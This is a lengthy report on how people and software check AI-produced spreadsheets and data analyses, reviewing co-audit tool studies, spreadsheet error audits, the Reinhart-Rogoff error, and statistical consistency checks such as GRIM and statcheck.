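In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) gave that name to any experience in which software helps a person check AI output, whether or not the software itself uses AI. They describe work with an AI system as a cycle in which the user writes a request, receives a response and audits it. The user may accept the response, find a mistake in it, or realize that the request was wrong. Such tools are most needed where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to see at a glance, and the paper's main example is spreadsheets.

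### Splitting a column into its steps

Microsoft presented two co-audit tools for Excel in 2023. One, ColDeco, is for checking columns that a language model has calculated. *ColDeco*, by Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, illustrates the tool with a table of 11 people's names. The user asks for a column of initials, and the model writes a short formula in code that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The top rows look right, but two people have no middle name, and their initials come out blank.

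ColDeco groups the rows that the code treats alike and shows one example from each group, in this case nine rows with initials and two without. The user can also split the column into helper columns, which hold the intermediate values. Fully expanded, they look like this for one row from each group:

| Name | First letter of first name | First letter of middle name | Those two joined | First letter of last name | Initials |
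|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | W | EMPTY | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

The user can see that the missing middle name caused the failure. ColDeco tags each value as, for example, empty, an error or positive, and groups rows that have the same tags. This exposes unusual cases but not wrong magnitudes. A salary with an extra zero would get the same tag as a correct one, so the reader would still have to notice it without help from the grouping.

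Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, who each judged four AI-generated columns, with seven minutes for each. They had helper columns for two of the four. The two fairly simple columns were correct, and the two more complex ones were wrong in a few rows. Participants approved the correct columns in 43 of 48 attempts, but correctly diagnosed the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. They got the diagnosis wrong in 12 of the remaining attempts and ran out of time in the other 16.

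Ferdowsi and colleagues tentatively conclude that people can diagnose generated code with ColDeco, and attribute the failures to time pressure. This reading seems too generous. The simple columns were also the correct ones, so a participant who approved every column would have judged all the simple ones correctly. Even when participants finished working on a faulty column in time, more than a third of their attempts ended in a wrong diagnosis.

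In a study of ColDeco, helper columns, which show intermediate values, did not help people diagnose faulty columns. One faulty column was supposed to mark television shows that were popular enough or had high enough ratings. Two of the 12 people with helper columns diagnosed it correctly, compared with seven of the 12 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but those with helper columns were less confident in their answers. The mistake was in the last of a chain of conditions, so users had to split the column four times to reach the values they needed. Participants rated helper columns about 4.5 out of 5, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Everyone also had grouped rows and a description of the code in words, so the study did not compare ColDeco with an ordinary spreadsheet.

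### Stepping through a formula

Microsoft's other tool, FxD, shows how Excel gets from a formula to its result. Suppose cell B2 holds 10,000 missed clinic appointments, B3 the $40 that each one costs, and B4 the $15 that the clinic recovers on average by seeing walk-in patients instead. FxD would show the net loss in steps like these:

- B2 × (B3 − B4)
- 10,000 × (40 − 15)
- 10,000 × 25
- 250,000

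If the formula pointed to an empty cell instead of B4, the second line would be 10,000 × (40 − 0), because Excel treats the empty cell as zero. A reader could easily question the zero, even though the resulting loss of $400,000 looks as plausible as $250,000. FxD also labels each value with the cell it came from and updates the steps as the user edits the formula.

Drosos, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *FxD*, asked 12 experienced Excel users to find planted faults in six formulas, three with FxD and three with Excel alone. The participants found 21 of 36 faults in each condition and were no faster with FxD. With so few attempts, the experiment would probably not have detected an improvement of 15 percentage points. The participants were also new to FxD and had to operate the experimenter's computer over a delayed video link.

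Several participants who had only Excel broke the formulas into parts by hand and produced their own intermediate values, so the study also did not compare seeing the steps with not seeing them. FxD saved them this work, which may explain why they felt more efficient with it. They rated the amount of information in FxD as about right and in Excel as slightly too little, but formulas with many named parts produced so many steps that some people felt overwhelmed.

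### How analysts check AI-written analyses

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a software company check AI-produced data analyses. Each analysis came with a written explanation, the code, the original data and a table for every major intermediate result. The researchers observed 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses.

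In 41 of the checks, the analysts began by asking what procedure the AI system had followed. They often turned to the data once something seemed wrong, and used the intermediate tables about as much as the original data and the final result. Some of their work consisted of the sanity checks that intermediate quantities are meant to allow. One analyst thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and went back to see how the system had counted them. Another checked whether a set of percentages added up to 100, and a third noticed that a merged table had the wrong number of rows.

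Seeing the workings could also mislead analysts. One task asked how many different products customers returned, but the AI system counted the units returned. An analyst used the system's own explanation and code to help work out what the answer should look like, found that the result matched, and approved it. This is much like the circular auditing that the PCAOB proposed to forbid. In at least five of the 39 checks on faulty analyses, the analyst noticed nothing wrong.

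These conditions favored the analysts. A practice task had shown them that the system made mistakes, and the researchers had prepared the intermediate tables themselves, often by breaking up code that did several things at once. An AI system may not provide such tables. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which some of the generated code computed the answer directly, with no intermediate values to inspect. One participant said of such a case, "I guess I would need to trust". Others told the system to add steps that would display more values.

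That experiment compared three ways of working with an AI system. One resembled ChatGPT. Another showed its assumptions and code at each step of the analysis, and the third laid out all its assumptions, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit the assumptions in both new designs. Eighteen people completed two tasks with each design, and every task contained two problems that the AI system would get wrong without help.

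Participants felt more in control with the new designs and found checking easier. The researchers had told everyone that finding the AI system's mistakes was their job, yet in 31 of the 108 attempts, people said they were finished when a problem remained. This happened 13 times with the chat design, 10 times with the full plan and 8 times with the step-by-step version. These differences could easily be due to chance.

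All three designs let users open the intermediate values, and every participant did. The results therefore show only that adding editable assumptions and steps made no clear difference to people who could already see these values. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, which is reasonable only if the inspections were thorough.

*WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool meant to spare users from reading code. As the model writes the code, the tool draws a diagram of the data operations and shows the state of the table before and after each one. Like the graph that Zhou and colleagues tested on school arithmetic, the diagram lets people follow the numbers without reading a paragraph or a program. Users can also step in before the analysis is finished.

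### Plans, pauses and evidence links

More recent tools work with agents, AI systems that carry out many actions on their own, and most of these tools involve the user earlier. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes the data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, Pista highlights the affected cells, shows the formula and its input data, and lets the user question or correct the step.

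An early version of Pista highlighted only the cells that had changed. Four of the eight people who tried it complained that they could not see how the agent had calculated the new values. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but this was impractical for a long column. In a later comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people used Pista and caught errors that Sabouri and colleagues believe the participants would have missed in a finished workbook. The result is encouraging, but Pista also paused and answered questions, so the benefit may not come from the displayed formulas.

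Commercial products have moved toward showing a plan first. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested such a feature for Microsoft's Excel Copilot. The agent asks questions about the task, then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps that the user can edit. If the user leaves a question unanswered, the agent states its assumption in the plan. The user can also run only the first few steps and look at the results before continuing.

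In a study of 24 people, those who planned first needed fewer rounds of correction and liked the tool better, but their finished workbooks were not noticeably different. Microsoft has since added the planning feature to Excel Copilot. Anthropic's Claude for Excel can also ask questions and present a plan, though as of June 2026 whether it did so was left to the model.

A reviewer would do well to have both a plan and a table of values, because they help catch different errors. A missing category of spending is usually easier to notice in a plan, but a salary with an extra zero will not show up there because a plan contains few numbers.

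Some agents now run too long for anyone to watch every step. *AdaLens* (2026) presents a system that turns a long analysis into a storyline of summaries and findings, linked to the data columns behind them. Users can tell the agent to elaborate on a finding or ignore it, and can pause or stop a line of work. Bai, Huang and Li's system BobFlow shows the data's path as a diagram, because chat hides the intermediate steps and scripts make them hard to pick out from the detail.

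Another approach is to attach evidence to each assumption. For *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) interviewed five professionals about AI-supported decisions. One asked about an estimate of 34–42%, "how did that number come to exist?" The paper's tool, also called Criticality, takes a report and a question and breaks the report's reasoning into parts that the user can edit. Beside each assumption, it shows passages from the report that support or contradict it, with a link to each one. It switches off assumptions that the evidence contradicts, but the user can turn them back on.

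Thirteen people used both Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro to make decisions based on a report. Raters who did not know which tool had been used judged the participants' reasons to be better with Criticality. But a tool that organizes an argument can improve the written reasons without helping anyone find a wrong number. The study is also small, and its authors have a commercial connection to the subject, since two work for Tableau Research, part of the software company Salesforce, and the third did the work as an intern there.

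### From a single session to months of review

Prototype studies like these are a good way to learn whether people can use a tool, which parts they open, and what they like. Some also measure whether people detect errors, but usually with too few attempts to find anything but a large effect. The people who build a tool normally run its study too, and participants may judge a new design generously when its makers are watching them use it.

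None of these sessions can show how people would use the tools after three months. Practice might help, since ColDeco's users rated the grouped rows more highly by the end of the session, and one user had only just begun to use them. But reviewers who rarely find an error might stop opening the helper columns. Gordon and colleagues suggest judging a co-audit tool by whether it is worth its users' time from week to week, which a laboratory session can't measure.

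A field trial might need only about 30 reviewers. If each reviewer checks ten analyses a week and 5% of them contain a gross error, each would see six or seven errors in three months. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a display raises detection from 40% to 60%, researchers would need roughly 95 errors in each group, or about 15 reviewers per group. They would also need to plant the errors or recheck every analysis to learn how many errors reviewers missed.

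### Checks that software can run

Once an AI system puts its intermediate values in cells or named variables, software can test them too. The simplest test is to recalculate everything. Checking units takes more preparation, because the software needs the unit of each input to work out the units of the results. It can infer some units from cell formats or headings such as "cost in dollars", but a column headed "cost" doesn't show whether the amounts are monthly or yearly. Unit checks would be much easier if the AI system labeled every value with its unit as it wrote the analysis, provided the labels were right.

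Software can also check that values fall within set limits, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage of appointments. Drosos and colleagues mention two research tools, CheckCell and ExceLint, that look for cells that don't fit with the others in their range. Finally, software can compare totals that should agree. The earlier estimate that missed appointments cost a city's clinics $4 million illustrates what each check can do.

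| Check | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | A total of $40 million instead of $4 million | A cost of $100 that should be $40 |
| Units | A monthly number of appointments used for a yearly loss | A yearly number that is twice too large |
| Range limits | 110% of appointments missed | 10% missed when the true figure is 5% |
| Totals that must agree | A clinic left out of the citywide total | A file that lists every appointment twice, which doubles the clinics' figures and the total alike |

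Tighter limits would catch more errors. If the clinics' missed-appointment rate was 5% last year, software could flag any rate outside 3% to 8%, including the system's 10%. Software can apply that range repeatedly, but someone has to know enough to choose it and to recognize when a real change, such as a transport strike, makes it too narrow.

A second AI model can make checks that are hard to write as rules, such as whether $100 is a reasonable cost for a missed appointment. Gordon and colleagues warn against relying only on a model to check itself. They cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and whom a judge fined after it wrongly confirmed that they were. A system can reduce this risk by prompting the model for the same fact several times and flagging answers that disagree, as the research tool ChatProtect does. Matching answers can still be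 wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Tools can also direct people's attention by showing the model's uncertainty. Gordon and colleagues describe an experimental search tool that colored measurements according to the model's confidence in them, which helped people spot incorrect information faster. The reviewer still decides whether a number is wrong, rather than receiving a verdict from a second model.

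### Dividing the work between people and software

A strong argument exists for leaving the job of checking arithmetic and units entirely to software. People often accept wrong answers from a calculator, and they miss more than a third of planted spreadsheet errors. Software can recalculate a thousand cells without getting tired, and the arithmetic mismatches it finds are almost never false alarms. A reviewer who repeats that work has less time to check the inputs and the method.

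People risk treating a partial check as a complete one. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021) gave 59 people a real cost-estimate spreadsheet from the energy company Enron, with nine faulty formulas, eight of them planted. One group worked without help. The others had a tool for highlighting suspicious formulas, which the researchers had set up to mark four of the nine faults.

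| Group | Average number of faults found, out of nine |
|---|---|
| No tool | 5.60 |
| Tool | 4.05 |
| Tool with prominent warnings | 6.26 |

Almost everyone who had the tool without prominent warnings found exactly the four highlighted faults and stopped, although their user manual included a warning that the tool might miss some. The third group also had the tool, but had to tick a box acknowledging this limitation before they started and saw a reminder when they tried to finish. They found significantly more faults than the other group with the tool, but not significantly more than the people without it. The tool never highlighted a correct formula. Real checkers raise false alarms, so people may rely on them less.

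This result counts against relying only on software that guesses which formulas look suspicious to review a spreadsheet. It is a weaker objection to recalculation, which covers every formula on the page, so a reviewer loses almost nothing by not repeating it. But a reviewer could get the same false confidence from a display that shows "all checks passed" if they assume the checks included the inputs.

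Judging whether an input is plausible takes knowledge of the subject. An analyst in Gu and colleagues' study rejected a list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. A language model could have caught that error too, so the knowledge doesn't always have to come from a person. But some facts are known only inside an organization, such as how much its clinics lose when a patient misses an appointment. Software can check an input against such a fact only if someone has recorded it and connected the record to the analysis.

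A display can show this division of work by putting each value's status beside it. For the clinic estimate, it could show that the multiplication and units are correct, that the number of appointments matches the booking system, and that nobody has yet compared the $100 with the clinics' accounts.

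## Records from practice: audits, published errors and professional rules

Auditors have searched spreadsheets in everyday use for errors since the 1980s. Their audits can give a rough idea of how common errors are and which kinds outsiders can find. They cannot give a detection rate, because auditors, unlike experimenters, do not know how many errors there are to find.

### What auditors find in working spreadsheets

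Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, combined seven audits covering 367 spreadsheets in total and reported errors in 24% of them. Among the 54 spreadsheets audited in 1997 or later, the share was 91%. The rise came from differences between the audits, not from worse spreadsheets. Most of the 367 came from British small-business tax returns, where inspectors counted only errors large enough to require extra tax and found them in 11% of those spreadsheets. Of the later auditors, Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted "major errors". Panko also thinks the later audits used better methods.

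By 2016, Panko had compiled data on 85 spreadsheets, each inspected by auditors for several days, and 94% contained errors. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) criticized an earlier version of this compilation. Thirty of the spreadsheets came from a consulting firm that reviewed unfinished financing models. The firm counted the "issues" it raised about first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Excluding these 30 lowers the share of spreadsheets with errors only from 94% to 91%, but in the earlier version it lowers the average share of cells with errors from 5.2% to about 1.3%.

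These percentages also don't measure how often the final answer was badly wrong. Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko that about 5% had serious errors.

In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), Powell, Baker and Lawson audited 50 working spreadsheets, half of which had more than about 1,300 formulas. They found 483 errors in 47 of the spreadsheets, affecting 1.79% of all formula cells. The most common type, with 182 cases, was a number typed directly into a formula. The current result can still be right, but someone may later update the number elsewhere and overlook the formula.

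Only six of the errors were wrong input data, and 13 were missing terms. Experiments suggest that omissions are much more common. In one that Panko cites, they made up 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet. The difference is probably because the auditors had no contact with the developers. They could notice a formula that didn't match its neighbors but could rarely tell that a salary was out of date or that a cost was missing. The audit therefore provides little evidence about wrong inputs, the errors that showing intermediate quantities should help most with. Aurigemma and Panko also suspect that the auditors missed errors because they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including time spent recording what they found.

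The auditors found 44% of the errors with a color-coded map that marks each cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. Automated tests found another 34%, but 90% of their warnings were for cells without errors. Changing inputs to see how the results responded worked poorly, partly because the auditors often could not tell inputs and outputs from other numbers. An AI system that labels its inputs, intermediate quantities and results would remove that obstacle.

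The same researchers also audited 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and identified 381 possible problems. According to *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), 177 of these were errors and 79 of the errors changed a result, whereas the original report of the audit gives 117 and 70. By either count, most of the possible problems were not errors, and at least 40% of the errors changed no result. The largest error in a workbook ranged from $220,000 to $110 million. One organization's five workbooks contained no errors.

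### Three years without the spreadsheet

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a study of government debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that growth averaged around 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of a country's annual output (GDP), but −0.1% when debt was higher. Politicians in the United States and Europe used the study to argue for spending cuts.

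Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the averages. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Herndon's professor Robert Pollin at first assumed Herndon must be wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on April 4, 2013, and Herndon, Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash posted a critique 11 days later.

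The published version, by Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, breaks the −0.1% down by country. These are the ten countries whose debt exceeded 90% of GDP at some point in the period:

| Country | Years with debt above 90% | Years Reinhart and Rogoff counted | Average growth they used | Average growth over all those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
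| Australia | 5 | 0 | None | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 25 | 0 | None | 2.6% |
| Canada | 5 | 0 | None | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 1 | −7.9% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

Reinhart and Rogoff averaged the seven national figures in the fourth column to get a growth rate of −0.1%. New Zealand's figure came from a single year, 1951, but counted as much as 19 years of British growth. The other six countries average 1.2%. Growth of −0.1% is believable for countries deep in debt, so a sanity check on the final figure would have found nothing wrong. A reader who saw all seven figures would probably have asked about New Zealand.

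The spreadsheet's formulas also showed that Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data continued to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This became the most famous error, and the World Economic Forum attributes the −0.1% to it. But Herndon and colleagues calculated that the row error alone would have lowered average growth only from the correct 2.2% to 1.9%.

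Reinhart and Rogoff left out the early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight. Either choice alone also gives an average of 1.9%, but together they give 0.3%, because New Zealand's only remaining year is 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year receives an eighth of the weight. The row error then lowers the average to 0.0%. Finally, someone had copied New Zealand's −7.6% as −7.9%, which was just enough to lower the rounded average to −0.1%.

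Finding these faults required different kinds of knowledge. Anyone who opened the formula could see that it covered the wrong rows. To notice the missing years, a reader had to compare the calculation with the available data, which showed New Zealand growing by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of the four omitted years. The weighting is partly a matter of judgment. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere, but they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never defended their choice. The spreadsheet could not show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

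Readers had one clue to the error from the beginning, because the study's bar chart showed growth of about 3.4% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, while its appendix gave 2.8%. The averages still went uncorrected for three years. We can't know whether publishing the country figures in 2010 would have led to an earlier correction, since the black plastic error went uncorrected for months even though both of the numbers being multiplied were on the page. But Herndon couldn't explain the averages from the published data, and he could within days of getting the working spreadsheet.

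### Testing the statistics that papers print

Psychology papers usually print the averages and test results behind their conclusions. Two checks use these numbers to find errors without the original data.

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test in 2016 to check whether a printed average is possible. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and gave it 3.47 on average. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible. A reader can check this without knowing how popular the product should be. However, the test can't find errors in two-decimal averages from 100 or more people, because with that many people every two-decimal average is possible.

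Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 articles they examined, and 36 of these contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed an error in every one. An impossible average may still be very close to the correct one, so it is better evidence of carelessness than of a large error.

The other check, a program called statcheck, recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Papers normally print the p-value beside a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Anyone with statistical software can calculate it from these two.

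Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, give the example of an author who means to write a test statistic of 12.03 but types 1.203. With 2 and 56 degrees of freedom, 12.03 gives a p-value below 0.001, but 1.203 gives about 0.31. Few readers would find 1.203 odd on its own, so the error is visible only because the p-value printed beside it doesn't match.

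Nuijten and colleagues ran the program statcheck on articles from eight psychology journals. Of the 16,695 articles with results that the program could read, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that did not match the other numbers. In 12.9%, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as significant. The researchers call this kind of mismatch a gross inconsistency, even when the difference is as small as 0.04 versus 0.06. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

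The journals' reviewers could see these numbers before publication, but they missed thousands of mismatches. Nobody knows how many others they caught, so the figures do not give a detection rate. But the figures show that people often fail to check a number even when everything they need is on the same line. Reviewers may do better with familiar quantities, since they can see right away that 20 pairs of pants is too many but need a calculation to check a p-value.

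Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among other results (0.97%). This fits Gelman's suggestion about the black plastic study, that researchers feel little urge to check a number that supports their story. Nuijten and colleagues note another possible explanation, that journals are more likely to publish results that errors have made significant.

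The program makes mistakes too. In 49 articles that researchers had checked by hand, it read about two-thirds of the results, missing many that were in tables or an unusual format. It also reported some correct p-values as errors because it ignores adjustments researchers make when they run many tests.

Two journals later made statcheck part of peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares them with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. The journals were not assigned at random, so other reforms may explain some of the difference. The result is still good field evidence that printing intermediate statistics can reduce errors when software checks them, but it does not show that people became better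 at noticing errors.

### Human and AI teams checking published research

Researchers can check more than a study's printed numbers by rerunning its code on its data. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps with this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce results from published social-science articles and looked for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with its help, and some were AI-led, with people giving the AI system as little guidance as possible.

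The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and the AI-led teams did so much less often. But the human-only teams found the most major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer major errors. AI-led teams reproduced results 37% of the time, which the researchers think could be useful when there is no time or money for a human check.

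AI systems have improved much since this experiment, so the 37% is probably far below what current systems can do. The gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams may last longer if it arose because people relied on the AI system instead of looking for themselves, but the experiment does not establish the cause. It also compared levels of AI help, not ways of displaying an analysis, so it cannot show whether seeing intermediate quantities helped any of the teams.

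### The errors that become public

Invented references are among the best-known errors in AI-written reports. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report after Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model in preparing the report. An outsider can check a reference by looking it up, but can rarely check a total without seeing the numbers used to calculate it.

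Numerical errors in AI-produced analyses are also less likely to become public because most budgets and forecasts stay inside the organizations that use them. In one survey, most finance professionals said they believed flawed AI content had reached clients, which suggests that public cases are only a small part of the problem. The survey did not measure how many of the flaws were wrong numbers, how large they were, or who found them. To find out, researchers would have to audit a random sample of AI-produced analyses, including those nobody had complained about.

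Public cases can also make showing intermediate quantities look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 published analyses each contain a gross error and half of them show their intermediate quantities. Readers catch ten errors in the analyses that show them and one in the rest. Ten of the 11 known cases then involve visible quantities. Showing them did help, but readers still missed 90 of the 100 errors in the analyses that showed them.

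The bias can also work the other way. If a colleague notices a misplaced zero in a draft because the numbers are shown, and corrects it, the error never becomes a public case.

### Rules that require visible workings

Some professional rules already require analysts to show their work. The UK government published the Aqua Book, its guidance on the quality of official analysis, after errors in a model forced it to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012. The guidance calls for analysts to document their data, assumptions and methods so that others can check and repeat the work, with more checking where more is at stake. The FAST standard, which many financial modelers use, is more specific about layout. It calls for breaking long formulas into short steps and placing the inputs to each calculation directly above its result.

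The evidence for rules like these is thin. Powell and colleagues found many papers that recommended ways of building spreadsheets but very few that tested them. In one test, by Kruck, students given one of three short guides made 4.2 to 4.6 errors on average, compared with 6.4 for students given none. One guide advised them to split complex formulas, and another to repeat the input data near the output. In Janvrin and Morrison's experiment, students who planned their spreadsheets with diagrams made errors in 7% of the links between formulas and inputs, compared with 10% for the others.

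These experiments counted the errors people made while building a spreadsheet. A rule could reduce such errors without making the remaining ones easier for a reviewer to find, and could even make them harder to find. Many guides recommend putting all inputs in one section, but Panko warns that this can make the logic harder to read, and found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets with and without such a section.

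Panko is also skeptical of sanity checks, in which someone looks over a spreadsheet's results to see whether they are reasonable. He compares this to treating a cold with whiskey, which is popular but doesn't work. People who find a few errors this way feel they are good at it, and people who find none conclude the spreadsheet has none. He still recommends the check because it takes little effort, but only as a first step. His criticism applies to errors of every size, though, and looking only for gross errors is easier.
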